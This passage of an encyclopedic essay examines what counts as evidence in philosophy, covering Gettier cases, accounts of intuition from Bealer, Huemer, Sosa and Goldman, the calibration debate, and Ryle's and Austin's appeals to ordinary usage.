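# Philosophical data: intuitions, ordinary usage and conceptual truisms as evidence in philosophy

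## What philosophers count as data

Philosophical data are whatever philosophers expect a theory in their field to fit or explain away. Astronomers can check a theory of planetary motion against observations of planets, but philosophers have no obvious instrument for observing knowledge, causation or justice, so they have usually turned to material that any reflective person can supply. This material is of three kinds. Case judgments are verdicts on whether a concept applies in a described case. Facts about ordinary usage are facts about how competent speakers use a word outside philosophy, including what they would refuse to say. Conceptual truisms, also called platitudes, are statements that seem obviously true to anyone who grasps the concepts in them.

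Intuitions, ordinary usage and conceptual truisms all bear on the question "what is knowledge?" One traditional answer, the justified-true-belief theory, is that a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P.

### A case judgment

The best-known objection to the theory comes from Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), which starts from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, that person is justified in believing Q.

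Gettier then described two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. By the assumption about deduction, Smith is justified in believing this too.

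Smith is unaware that he, not Jones, will get the job, and that he too has ten coins in his pocket. So the statement that Smith deduced is true, although he deduced it from something false. Smith also believes it and is justified in believing it. All three conditions hold, yet it seems clear that Smith does not know it. The statement is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, which he has not counted, but he believes it because he counted the coins in Jones's.

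"Smith does not know" is a case judgment. If it is correct, the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. One case is enough to show this, even though Smith never existed, because the definition covers every possible case. The case leaves open whether the three conditions are necessary, so someone persuaded by it could keep all of them and look for a fourth.

Philosophers argue in the same way about other subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) includes an example about scientific explanation. According to one theory, to explain a fact is to deduce it from truths that include a law of nature. But one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the height of the sun and the laws of optics, and it seems clear that the shadow does not explain the flagpole's height.

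### A fact of usage and a truism

"I know the shop is open, but it may be closed" sounds wrong, while "I believe the shop is open, but it may be closed" sounds fine. This contrast is a fact about how people use the word "know", and speakers can hear it without a theory of knowledge.

One conceptual truism is that people can only know things that are true. Someone who is convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know that it is, because the capital is Canberra. Philosophers call this feature of knowledge "factivity".

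The truism explains the fact of usage only in part. It rules out "I know it, but it is false", but the odd sentence contains the weaker phrase "may be closed", and a belief can be true even though the believer's evidence leaves some chance of error. So something more has to explain the oddity. Perhaps knowledge requires evidence that leaves no room for error, in which case the sentence contradicts itself. Or perhaps the speaker presents the matter as settled by saying "I know" and then treats it as unsettled. That would make the sentence strange to say without making it false, and the oddity would be evidence about conversation rather than about knowledge.

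Ordinary usage also sometimes conflicts with the truism that only truths can be known. Löwe and Müller (2009), in *Data and phenomena in conceptual modelling*, call it a plain empirical fact that people sometimes apply "know" to things that are not true, without any apparent mistake. A football supporter might say after a lost final, "I just knew we were going to win", and friends would not object to the word. As Löwe and Müller describe the debate, a defender of the truism can reply that people are sometimes confused about their own concepts, that the remark may have a non-literal reading, or that such examples are irrelevant to philosophy. The non-literal reading looks like the best reply in this case, because the supporter, if pressed, would probably say only "well, I was sure of it". The claim of irrelevance is the weakest reply, because it would protect any theory of knowledge from any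 evidence about what people say.

### Data and theory

The justified-true-belief definition is a theory, and the verdict on Smith, the odd sentence and the truism are data for it. Data differ from theory in their role in an inquiry, and a statement can have both roles. For example, "what is known is true" is a datum and also the first clause of the definition.

That is why the theory fits the truism. A theory fits a datum when we would expect the datum if the theory were true. A theory conflicts with a datum when the datum would be false or unlikely if the theory were true, as the justified-true-belief theory conflicts with the verdict on Smith. To explain a datum away is to keep the theory and explain why the datum seemed true or important when it was not. A defender of the theory could hold, for example, that Smith does know, and that readers deny it because they notice how lucky Smith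 is and mistake luck for ignorance. This explanation needs independent support. It is stronger if people make the same mistake about luck in other cases, where everyone can agree that it is a mistake, and very weak if the only evidence for the mistake is that it would save the theory.

The odd sentence about the shop shows a milder form of explaining away. If justification can fall short of certainty, as Gettier assumed, the theory seems to allow that many people know things on evidence that leaves room for error. They could then apparently say truthfully, "I know it, but it may be false". A defender can reply that the sentence is sometimes true but always misleading. The defender accepts the datum that the sentence sounds wrong, and denies only that the nature of knowledge explains why.

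A single observation may not be enough to establish a datum. In the philosophy of science, James Bogen and James Woodward distinguish data from phenomena. A single thermometer reading of melting lead may be off because of a draught. Many readings, taken by people who know what can go wrong, support the claim that lead melts at 327 °C. A theory of lead's crystal structure has to explain this stable fact, the phenomenon, rather than the individual readings. Löwe and Müller apply the distinction to philosophy. One person's remark about knowledge, or one philosopher's armchair verdict, is local and may be idiosyncratic. Collecting more of them helps only up to a point, since averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. Philosophers mostly use the word "data" for what theories should fit, and in that sense one reader's judgement that Smith does not know is not yet the datum that Smith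 does not know.

### What makes something a datum

Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2024), in *Is There A Sound Philosophical Method?*, summarise the account from their book *Philosophical Methodology: From Data to Theory* (2022). They describe data as "inquiry-constraining starting points" that serve as "common currency" for theorists. By this they mean that theorists of every persuasion should attend to the data, even if not everybody accepts them, and that a theorist who rejects one has a duty to defend the rejection.

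The book favours an epistemic theory of data over sociological, psychological, linguistic and metaphysical ones. On this theory, a datum is a pretheoretical consideration that inquirers, taken collectively, have good epistemic reason to believe. The number of people who accept "Smith does not know" therefore does not by itself settle whether it is a datum.

The word "pretheoretical" is hard to apply to Gettier's example. Gettier could hardly have invented Smith without the definition in view, because he built the story to satisfy its three conditions. Still, a reader who has never met the definition can judge that Smith does not know, so the verdict does not need the theory's support, even though the theory led Gettier to it. The argument also needs the claim that Smith is justified, which is harder to classify. "Justified", in the relevant sense, is largely a philosopher's word, and it is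 not obvious that anyone has a view on that claim before doing some theory.

On their method, a theorist must accommodate the data, by offering a theory on which they are likely to be true, and explain them, by saying why they hold. For either task, the theorist may instead give an adequate argument for not doing it. A theory can accommodate data without explaining them. Suppose someone proposes that knowledge is justified true belief except in cases like Smith's. The proposal accommodates the verdict on Smith but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't say what is wrong with Smith's belief. Nolfi (2026) uses this distinction in *Explaining the Normative Significance of Epistemic Evaluation*, taking as a datum the ordinary conviction that epistemic evaluation bears on what people ought to believe, and asking theorists to explain it and not merely accommodate it.

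A theorist must then defend and explain the theory's own claims and make them cohere with one another and with the best available picture of the world. Bengson and colleagues also forbid cherry-picking. Simplicity and similar virtues, if they count at all, only break ties between theories that do about equally well on everything else. On this method, a theory of knowledge that got the Smith case wrong could not be excused because it was very simple.

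Stoljar (2025), reviewing the book in *Philosophical Methodology*, praises its discussion of data but doubts that the method adds much to the general principles of rational inquiry, such as believing according to one's evidence. The doubt seems fair with respect to the handling of data. If it is right, philosophical data are just the evidence in philosophical inquiries, and we can ask the same questions about them as about any other evidence, including how it can lose its force.

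### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Evidence is defeasible when it supports a conclusion unless something else outweighs or undermines it. The philosopher John Pollock developed the most widely used account of how this happens. In an example from his *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black swan in Australia. The observer must give up the conclusion but has no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white. With a valid deductive argument, nobody can rationally give up the conclusion without also giving up a premise.

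Pollock calls a consideration that forces such a retreat a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. The black swan is a conclusive one. If Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, that is a weaker one, because ornithologists are usually right about birds but Herbert could be wrong.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not indicate the truth in the circumstances, whether or not the conclusion is false. Suppose that Simon, whom the observer has found very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's testimony gives no reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. But it removes the reason Herbert's word gave for doubting it, and if the observer had no other reason for doubt, she may return to her original conclusion. Similarly, if a wall looks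 grey and one then notices how dim the light is, the wall may still be grey, but its looking grey is no longer much of a reason to think so.

In Smith's case, a rebutting defeater would be an argument that he does know after all, perhaps from a theory of knowledge that is otherwise well supported. An undercutting defeater would be evidence that readers' verdicts depend on which story they read just before, since the order of reading has nothing to do with what Smith knows. Such evidence would remove an objection to the justified-true-belief theory, but would not be evidence that the theory is true.

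Sometimes the evidence on two sides cancels out. Suppose two people come in from outside, and one says it is raining while the other denies it. If they are equally reliable as far as anyone can tell, Pollock concludes that one should believe neither. Whether the same applies to philosophers who disagree about a case depends on whether they are equally reliable judges of it, which is disputed.

### The word "intuition"

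Philosophers now commonly call a verdict like the one on Smith an "intuition". Used this way, the term means a state in which something seems true without conscious inference, though philosophers disagree about what sort of state that is.

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka blamed the popularity of the word "intuition" on linguistics. Noam Chomsky and his followers would show a speaker a sentence and ask whether it was grammatical. According to Stich and Tobia, in *Intuition and Its Critics*, an answer comes to mind almost at once, without conscious reasoning, and the linguist takes it as evidence about the grammar in the speaker's mind. Philosophers noticed the resemblance to their own use of cases. According to Hintikka (1999), in *The emperor's new intuitions*, they imitated what they took to be Chomsky's method but left out its foundations. Chomsky, a Cartesian, had at least an implicit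 theory of why such judgments deserved trust, while most of his imitators had none.

Later counts support only part of this history. Andow (2015), in *How "Intuition" Exploded*, searched the journal archive JSTOR for "intuition" and related words. They appeared in about 22% of philosophy articles from 1900–1909 and about 54% of those from 2000–2009, with most of the growth after 1950, which roughly fits Hintikka's dates. But over the same century the share in finance journals rose from about 7% to 47%, and the words became more common across most of the disciplines in the archive. Chomsky's influence on philosophers cannot explain the rise in finance journals. Ashton and Mizrahi, in *Intuition Talk is Not Methodologically Cheap*, found philosophers writing of intuitions in the nineteenth century, some of them already using the word to mean that something appears true to the intellect. Hintikka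 was therefore wrong that such talk was nearly absent before the 1960s. His complaint that philosophers lacked a reason to trust their intuitions does not depend on the dates.

Counting uses of the word "intuition" and its relatives is a poor guide to method. An economist can call a result "counter-intuitive" without using an intuition as evidence, and Gettier's argument relies on a judgment about a case although he never uses the word. "Case judgment" is the safer term because it covers a verdict about Gettier's character Smith whether that verdict came from immediate insight, reasoning or a habit learned in philosophical training.

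The neutral term is also useful for discussing language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text and then usually undergo further training to answer in preferred ways. If we ask a model about Smith, it will give a verdict, and we can study that verdict without assuming that the model has intuitions.

### The questions in dispute

Why should a verdict about an imaginary job applicant, or a fact about English, be evidence about knowledge itself and not just about people's idea of it? Some philosophers answer that an intuition that something is true is evidence that it is true. Others deny that intuitions serve as the evidence, and point to the arguments that accompany the cases. On either view, it matters whether people's verdicts stay the same across cultures, wordings and levels of training, and how strong a theory must be before it is reasonable to keep it and give up a conflicting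 verdict. Language models raise the further questions of whether a system trained on human text can obtain philosophical data or only inherits a record of other people's, and whether it can tell a datum that should overturn a theory from one that a theorist may explain away.

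## The view that intuitions are evidence for what they say

When readers consider Gettier's case, it seems true to them that Smith does not know. Philosophers who treat this verdict as evidence usually hold that if something seems true to a person who has no ground for doubting it, that person has some reason to believe it. Most people already accept this about perception. Someone who seems to see a squirrel on the lawn may believe there is one without first proving that eyes are trustworthy.

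Saul Kripke, whose arguments about names and necessity rely heavily on cases, strongly endorsed the view. In *Naming and Necessity*, he noted that some philosophers consider intuitive content very inconclusive evidence, but he thought it "very heavy evidence in favor of anything" and did not know what more conclusive evidence one could ultimately have (quoted in Lamblin 2012, *Intuitions and Experimental Philosophy*). According to Ashton and Mizrahi, the philosopher Michael Devitt later asked Kripke whether his judgments had seemed immediately true to him, without reasoning, and Kripke said they had.

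The best support for the view comes from beliefs that appear to have no other backing. People seem justified in believing that nothing can be red and green all over at once, and that if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, then Ann is taller than Cy. Few of them could cite an experiment or an argument for either belief. An empiricist may suspect that the justification comes, unnoticed, from long experience of coloured things and tall people. But believers cannot cite that experience either, and they seem no less justified for it.

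On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, having an intuition gives a person defeasible justification for its content, which the person can then use as evidence for or against a theory. The view therefore does not turn philosophical arguments into arguments about psychology. Gettier's premise is that Smith does not know, and he needs no premise about his own state of mind.

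### What sort of state an intuition is

David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. If so, the view that intuitions are evidence for their contents faces a problem, because a belief would then support itself. Richard Foley imagined a person who believes P even though their evidence for it falls just short of what justified belief requires. If merely believing P counted in P's favour, that belief would become justified just by being held. Defenders of the view therefore need intuitions to be a state distinct from belief.

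George Bealer takes an intuition to be a conscious episode that he calls an intellectual seeming. Consider the claim that if P or Q is true, then P and Q are not both false. A student may at first have no sense of whether this is true, and a moment later it just seems true. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), Bealer argues that a person can have such a seeming without the matching belief, or the belief without the seeming. It still seems true to him that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. He does not believe this principle, because he knows Russell's paradox: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. On the other hand, he believes many theorems whose proofs he has read, though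 they seem neither true nor false to him.

Hunches also differ from intuitions. Someone guessing which hand holds a coin may have a hunch that it is the left, but the hunch vanishes when the right hand opens to show the coin. Bealer adds that the content of a philosophical intuition seems necessary. People expect a house to fall when someone digs away the ground under it, but it does not seem to them that the house *must* fall, in the way that it seems that if P is true, not-P must be false.

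Albert Casullo, in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori* (2012), finds this last condition hard to reconcile with mathematics, since many mathematicians know that a theorem is true and have no view on whether it is necessary. He also objects that Bealer separates intuitions from ordinary physical expectations only by how they feel. We cannot tell from how a state feels whether experience helped to produce it. A reader's verdict on Smith might come from years of hearing people use the word "know", and we could find that out only through psychology. This objection allows that intuitions are evidence, but it undermines the claim that they are evidence independent of experience.

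Elijah Chudnoff holds that when someone has an intuition, a proposition seems true to them and they also seem to be aware of what makes it true. Someone who imagines folding a circle along a diameter, and finds that the halves coincide, seems to see why a circle is symmetrical about its diameters. This "presentational" account gives a better idea of why an intuition should justify anything, but it may exclude many judgments about cases. In Gettier's example, some readers can explain that Smith lacks knowledge because he counted the wrong man's coins, while others are sure he lacks it but cannot say why.

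Ernest Sosa's account of intuition does not require any special feeling. In a 1996 formulation that Ashton and Mizrahi quote, an intellectual seeming is an inclination to believe something on the basis of understanding it, without help from reasoning or memory. Bealer objects that while writing he is inclined to believe countless things about numbers, yet has no intuitions about numbers then. Sosa's later account seems to avoid this objection by counting only the attraction a person feels toward a proposition while considering it. On that account, the attraction is a rational intuition only if it comes from a competence, meaning an ability to reliably tell true propositions of that kind from false ones. A competent thinker can still be wrong, and thinkers cannot tell just by introspection whether they have the competence.

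### Phenomenal conservatism

Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism is much less demanding. As he states it in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Phenomenal Conservatism*, if it seems to a person S that P, and S has no defeaters for P, then the seeming gives S at least some justification for believing P. The principle applies to perception, memory and introspection as well as to intuition. In *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism* (2007), Huemer argues that there is no reason to rank intuition above perception as a source of justified belief.

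He also argues that no one can be justified in denying the principle. Every belief that is a serious candidate for justification, he says, ultimately rests on how things seem, and a belief is justified only if what it rests on can justify it. So if seemings cannot justify, no belief is justified, including the belief that seemings cannot justify. Laurence BonJour replies that a critic need only accept that *some* seemings justify. This reply seems right, and it matters here because a person can trust seemings about squirrels and simple logic while doubting seemings about imaginary job applicants.

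Critics have also looked for seemings that plainly justify nothing. In Peter Markie's example, a brain malfunction makes it seem to someone looking at a walnut tree that somebody planted it on 24 April 1914. Phenomenal conservatism implies that this person has some justification for believing the date if nothing counts against it. Huemer accepts this implication, but points out that any normal adult has a defeater, since people cannot tell when a tree was planted just by looking at it. He adds that the example is hard to imagine, so verdicts about it deserve little confidence. This second reply creates a problem for defenders of intuitions, because many famous philosophical cases are at least as strange, such as Ned Block's, in which the citizens of China organise themselves to work like a single brain.

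Susanna Siegel's example is closer to philosophical practice. Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and her belief makes his face look angry to her. By Huemer's principle, that look gives her some justification for the belief that caused it. Similarly, a philosopher who has defended a theory for twenty years may find its verdicts obvious because of the theory. Hanna (2011), in *Against Phenomenal Conservatism*, likewise rejects the principle because of what it would let beliefs justify. Some defenders reply that Jill's belief is justified although she is irrational or at fault. A philosopher who learns that her theory has influenced her intuitions in this way acquires an undercutting defeater, but otherwise she keeps the justification.

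So the principle supports much less than Kripke claimed. If a reader finds it obvious that Smith does not know, the principle implies only that the reader has "some" justification for believing this, which may be slight. It does not specify how much support a theory needs to outweigh that justification.

### Possessing a concept

In *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999), Bealer argues that reliability alone does not explain why intuitions are evidence. He imagines beings on a distant planet who telepathically cause a creature to guess that certain very difficult theorems are true. The guesses are always right, but guessing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true still gives the creature no reason to believe it. Bealer concludes that a basic source of evidence must have a necessary connection to truth, which he finds in what it is to understand a concept.

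In Bealer's main example, a woman writing a private journal starts using a new word, "multigon", for pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures. She has never considered whether triangles are multigons. Suppose that her word expresses a definite concept, which covers either every closed straight-sided figure or only those with five or more sides, and that she fully understands it. If the concept covers triangles, then when she considers them with a clear head, it will seem to her that they can be multigons; if it does not, it will seem to her that they cannot. If her intuitions did not match her concept, he says, we should conclude that she had no definite concept or was not thinking clearly. People can also have beliefs involving a concept they do not fully understand. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has beliefs about arthritis, but he misunderstands the concept, because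 arthritis is a disease of the joints.

Bealer's definition generalises the example. It concerns claims of the form "to be F is to be A". A thinker settles such a claim with "a priori stability" on reaching a level of intelligence, attention and conceptual resources at which a theory systematising the thinker's intuitions affirms it. Further improvement must also leave that result unchanged, as long as the thinker still understood the claim in the same way. Full understanding is the way of understanding for which, necessarily, a claim is true if and only if someone who understood it in that way could settle with a priori stability that it is true.

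The claim that to be water is to be H₂O forces an amendment, because it is true but nobody could settle it by reflection. Bealer still requires that whatever a thinker could stably settle is true, but he weakens the converse. For a true claim, the thinker need only be able to settle that some counterpart of it is true, such as one about an imagined planet whose rivers hold something that plays the part of water.

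The theory implies that people who fully understand the concept of knowledge would get the nature of knowledge right if they systematised their intuitions under good enough conditions, though individual intuitions could still be false. Bealer thinks that human beings may approach such conditions only by working together over generations, and that they might never come close enough. The theory therefore does not establish that any actual verdict is correct. A defender of the justified-true-belief theory could say that readers who deny that Smith knows have an imperfect grasp of the concept, and the definition gives no way to check whose grasp is imperfect.

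Alvin Goldman's view is more modest. In *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (Goldman 2002), he and Joel Pust agree that a basic source of evidence must reliably indicate the truth of its contents. They think intuitions best meet this condition if they are taken to be about the thinker's own concepts, understood as psychological structures. The verdict that Smith does not know is then evidence that the reader's concept of knowledge excludes cases like Smith's.

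Goldman, in *Philosophical intuitions* (2007), finds support for the idea that philosophers are studying concepts in the way they treat imaginary cases. They give an invented example as much weight as a real one. This would be odd if they were investigating a natural phenomenon, since chemists don't learn what lead is from an imagined sample. But an imagined case is as useful as a real one for finding out where a concept applies.

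On this reading, if one reader says that Smith knows and another says that he does not, both may be right, each about a different concept. But then they are not arguing about the same thing. Goldman's method can reach a general conclusion about knowledge only if people's concepts are largely alike, and one person's intuitions cannot establish that.

### Whether rejecting intuitions defeats itself

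Some empiricists reject intuitions altogether and hold that only experience and observation supply evidence. Bealer argued that they cannot do this coherently, in his half of a symposium with P. F. Strawson, *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992). He chiefly has in mind W. V. O. Quine, whose empiricism he reduces to three principles:

- A person's evidence consists only of experiences and observations.
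- A theory is justified for someone exactly when it forms all or part of the simplest overall theory that explains most of that person's evidence.
- The natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, are that simplest theory.

Bealer then asks whether the three principles are themselves justified. By their own standard, they are justified only if they belong to the natural sciences in their simplest form. But they contain the words "justified", "simplest", "explain" and "evidence", which are not among the basic terms of any natural science. Nor can a Quinean define these words in scientific terms, because Quineans hold that science in its simplest form has no need of definitions or statements about sameness of meaning. So the principles are not justified by their own standard.

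A Quinean might replace "justified" with a scientific stand-in, perhaps a complex description of behaviour. Bealer answers that the Quinean must then show that the stand-in has something to do with justification, which requires a claim about meaning, definition or purpose of the kind that Quineans have given up. Bealer himself counts intuitions as evidence alongside experiences. People's intuitions about what counts as evidence can then support principles about evidence.

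The argument works against anyone who holds all three principles in this strict form, but many people who distrust case judgments do not. They can drop the third principle and let empirical studies of human reasoning into the best overall theory. Bealer thinks that simplifying this larger theory would again remove words like "justified", but he claims only that this is plausible.

Bealer makes a broader argument in the same paper. Empiricists have to begin by classifying things as observations, theories or simple explanations, and he claims that they rely on intuitions to do this. If these intuitions are unreliable, so is everything built on them, and later corrections will not help because they rely on the same classifications. If the intuitions are reliable, then our intuitions that intuitions are evidence should be reliable for the same reason.

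That last step is weak, because people classify observations all their lives and often find out when they get one wrong. They get no comparable training in judging whether intuitions are evidence, so they could be good at one task and bad at the other. Shaffer and Warnick object in *Bursting Bealer's Bubble* that the argument begs the question against Quine by assuming foundationalism, the view that justification starts from beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. For Quine, the initial classifications are open to revision along with everything else. Casullo adds that an empiricist can admit that some things strike us as obvious without conscious reasoning. The empiricist denies that this evidence is independent of experience, and Bealer has not shown that it is.

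Even if Bealer's argument succeeds completely, a critic could still trust intuitions about evidence and explanation but not verdicts on elaborate imaginary cases. Bealer's defenders can fairly ask such critics where they draw the line, since "Smith does not know" is quite similar in kind to "that is poor evidence".

### Calibration

Robert Cummins objected that nobody has checked whether philosophical intuitions are accurate. Someone who doubts a telescope can look through it at a distant tower, then walk over to the tower and compare. To check intuitions about knowledge in the same way, a philosopher would need another way to find out which cases are cases of knowledge, and anyone who had one would not need the intuitions. Cummins therefore advised philosophers to "dismiss philosophical intuition as epistemologically valueless" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

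In reply, the encyclopedia concedes that independent checks seem unlikely to work for most philosophical intuitions, but rejects the demand for them. If we could trust a source only after checking it against another, we would have to check the second against a third, and so on without end. Perception and memory would fail this requirement too, since testing eyesight with a ruler requires seeing the ruler, and testing a memory against a diary requires remembering whose diary it is.

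This shows that Cummins's demand is too strong as a general rule, but not that intuition is on a par with perception. Sight and touch could disagree but mostly agree, and expectations based on what we see turn out right or wrong regardless of what we hope. A source can fail such checks even if none of them is fully independent.

Bealer proposes checking a supposed source of evidence for consistency, corroboration by other people, and confirmation by other sources. Tea-leaf reading fails all three checks. Intuitions, he argues, are largely consistent, and many apparent conflicts disappear once we draw a distinction. For example, there seem to be fewer odd numbers than whole numbers, but there also seem to be equally many, since the two can be paired off with none left over. Both intuitions are correct, in different senses of "fewer". He also finds impressive agreement between people about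 elementary cases, a claim that survey researchers have since tested.

On confirmation, however, Bealer claims only that experience seldom contradicts intuitions, which he attributes to the two being mostly about different things. This is a weak form of success, since he himself describes a political authority who passes the same checks by saying only what nobody can test. Bealer says we may dismiss this authority because the best theory built on our other evidence does not count the authority as reliable. He says we may not dismiss intuition in the same way because it is as basic a source as sight or touch, but his reason for calling it basic is that it intuitively seems so.

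Casullo concludes that this defence ends in a stalemate, the same problem that Bealer finds in his opponents, who can justify their method only by using it. Some circularity is probably unavoidable in defending any basic source of evidence, but if we accept it, we have no easy way to exclude crystal balls. In *The Coherence of Empiricism* (2000), Casullo advises believers in a priori knowledge to stop trying to prove empiricism incoherent and to gather empirical support for their own position. There are partial checks on some intuitions. Russell's paradox exposed a false intuition about sets, and proofs confirm many intuitions in elementary logic. But there is no accepted method of proof for checking intuitions about knowledge or right action.

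### How intuitions could track the facts

People also trust telescopes because opticians can explain how light from the tower produces the image. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral intuitions have no such connection with moral facts. In a well-known case, a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor for the organs, and it seems clear that this would be wrong. We explain why a physicist sees a track in a cloud chamber by supposing that a particle went through it, but Harman said we need only facts about the psychology and upbringing of the person judging to explain why the killing seems wrong.

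Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field raised a similar problem about mathematics. If numbers are outside space and time, they cannot affect our beliefs. Field concluded that if it appears impossible to explain how our beliefs about a subject could reflect the facts about it, this undermines those beliefs, whatever initially supported them. In Pollock's terms, such a discovery is an undercutting defeater, so phenomenal conservatism does not protect the beliefs from it.

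One reply is that Harman's principle rules itself out. If people may believe only what helps to explain their experiences, they may not believe the principle, since its truth explains nobody's experiences. This reply works against the strict principle, but recent critics claim only that intuitions lose their force as evidence once we can explain them fully without assuming that they are true.

Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Joel Pust among others, relies on the fact that truths about knowledge, if there are any, are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. So once psychologists explain why we have our intuitions, nothing remains to explain about why we are right. This seems too easy. If a head injury left a man convinced of ten difficult theorems, all of them true, the theorems could not have been false and the injury would explain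 his convictions, but it would still be a coincidence that he was right about all ten.

Bealer's account of concepts is meant to show that the match between intuition and truth is no coincidence. On that account, anyone whose considered intuitions about knowledge were systematically wrong would not fully possess the concept, so the link between intuition and truth comes with understanding and requires no signal from an abstract realm. Bealer expects the account to help with Benacerraf's problem too. But people with a slightly different concept would be equally reliable about theirs. This matters a great deal for right action, though perhaps not much for multigons, because a community could be perfectly reliable about its own concept of rightness and still wonder whether to act on it.

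Sosa denies that intuition needs a channel like the one that carries light to the eye. He holds that people can judge simple arithmetic correctly just by understanding it, and can rely on this ability without knowing how it works. That is plausible for arithmetic, where independent proofs and everyday counting show that the ability exists, but it is in doubt whether people have such an ability in philosophy.

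Goldman can offer the plainest explanation. A concept is a structure in the thinker's mind that helps to cause their verdicts, so the verdicts can indicate its content, as a symptom indicates an illness. Goldman calls the result a defence of intuitions within a naturalistic framework. In ethics, accepting it means granting Harman most of what he wanted, since the verdict on the surgeon becomes evidence about our moral concepts and leaves open whether killing the visitor is wrong. Whether as much is lost with knowledge depends on what knowledge is. Our concept of a bachelor settles what a bachelor is, but the nature of lead does not depend on our concept of it. Goldman's evidence would be enough for a theory of knowledge if knowledge is like bachelorhood in this respect, but not if it is like lead.

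## Ordinary usage as evidence

If readers deny that Smith knows because they have mastered the word "know", then the way people use that word outside philosophy should be evidence too. Aristotle often argued from what people do and do not say. In the twentieth century a group of philosophers made such arguments their main method, first around Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge and then, from about 1945 to 1970, in Oxford. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, the name "ordinary language philosophy" began as a term of derision, and these philosophers shared a method but no single theory. They thought philosophers often create their own puzzles by departing from the ordinary use of a familiar word.

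### Why everyday words might deserve trust

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought speakers could rely on their mastery of everyday words because of how they acquire it. In *Ordinary Language*, Ryle (1953) wrote that people learn to use "know" in "the hard school of daily life". He compared it to "revoke", the bridge player's word for failing to follow suit when one could have. The other players will soon correct anyone who uses "revoke" as they please. Similarly, someone who says that Ann knows the shop is open will have to take it back if the shop is closed. Ryle contrasted these words with philosophers' terms such as "cognize". Nobody has to use "cognize" correctly in daily life, so philosophers can make it mean whatever suits their theories.

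This partly answers Cummins's complaint that nobody has calibrated philosophical intuitions. Speakers have had their use of "know" corrected for years, although by other speakers and not against an independent measure of knowledge. This correction helps least with cases like Smith's, which are so rare that few people have had any practice with them.

Ryle also distinguished the *use* of a word from *usage*. A usage is a custom, and finding out how widespread it is takes research. A use is a technique, like paying with coins. A child who can pay for sweets and check the change will not get better at it by learning how many people in other towns pay the same way. Ryle therefore thought it pointless for philosophers to appeal to "what everyone says". A philosopher who describes the use of "know" is describing a skill they already have. The subject is also not limited to English, since the German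 "Ursache" does the same job as "cause", and a question about that job is about both words.

On this account, the football supporter who "just knew" that the team would win is exaggerating, and so using "know" in a non-standard way. That seems right, but Ryle gives no method for settling disagreements about which uses are standard. He says only that such disputes are philosophically uninteresting. If two competent speakers describe their own skill in using a word differently, it is hard to see how to resolve the disagreement without finding out what other people say.

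J. L. Austin, Ryle's colleague at Oxford, took disagreement more seriously. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), he recommended examining "what we should say when", and what we would mean by it. He argued that the words people have inherited contain distinctions that have proved useful over many generations, so these are likely to be sounder and subtler than any a philosopher invents in an afternoon. People who seem to disagree about what to say have usually imagined the situation differently, and they disagree less as they fill in the details. Any remaining disagreement is worth investigating, because it may show that they classify things differently.

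Austin held that ordinary language is the first word but not the last, and that "in principle it can everywhere be supplemented and improved upon and superseded". Its distinctions come mostly from practical life and were drawn without instruments such as microscopes. Superstition and error also get into language and sometimes survive there. He expected the method to work well for excuses, where people have had to draw fine distinctions, and badly for time, where ordinary language is less rich. He also preferred subjects that philosophers had not already discussed heavily, since their theories tend to enter everyday speech.

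Knowledge meets only one of these conditions. People need to distinguish those who know from those who are guessing, but philosophers have been arguing about the word since Plato.

### "By mistake" and "by accident"

In Austin's best-known example, your donkey and mine graze in the same field, and I decide to shoot mine. In one story I kill the donkey I aim at, then discover that it is yours. In the other I aim at my own donkey, but the animals move as I fire, and I hit yours. Austin asks what I should say on your doorstep, and leaves the answer to the reader.

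Most English speakers would say that I shot your donkey by mistake in the first story and by accident in the second. In the first, I hit what I aimed at, but I took your donkey for mine. In the second, I was right about which donkey was which, but the shot went wrong. So a mistake of this kind is taking one thing for another, while in an accident things don't go as the agent set out to make them go. Many people can hear this difference even if they have never put it into words.

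The distinction is useful to a theory of responsibility. Suppose a philosopher proposes that people are fully to blame only for what they intend. In neither story did I intend to shoot your donkey, so the proposal seems to treat them alike. But in the first story I did intend to shoot the animal I shot. The difference between the two ordinary phrases thus shows that the philosopher has to specify which description of the act matters.

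Austin applied the same care to a real trial, Regina v. Finney (1874). Finney, an attendant in a lunatic asylum, asked a patient, Thomas Watkins, to get out of the bath, and then another attendant distracted Finney with a question. Thinking Watkins had got out, Finney reached down to run clean water, turned on the hot tap and scalded Watkins to death. Finney said that he "made a mistake in the tap". The judge told the jury that Finney was not liable if they found "inadvertence not amounting to culpability", which the judge equated with an accident. The jury acquitted Finney.

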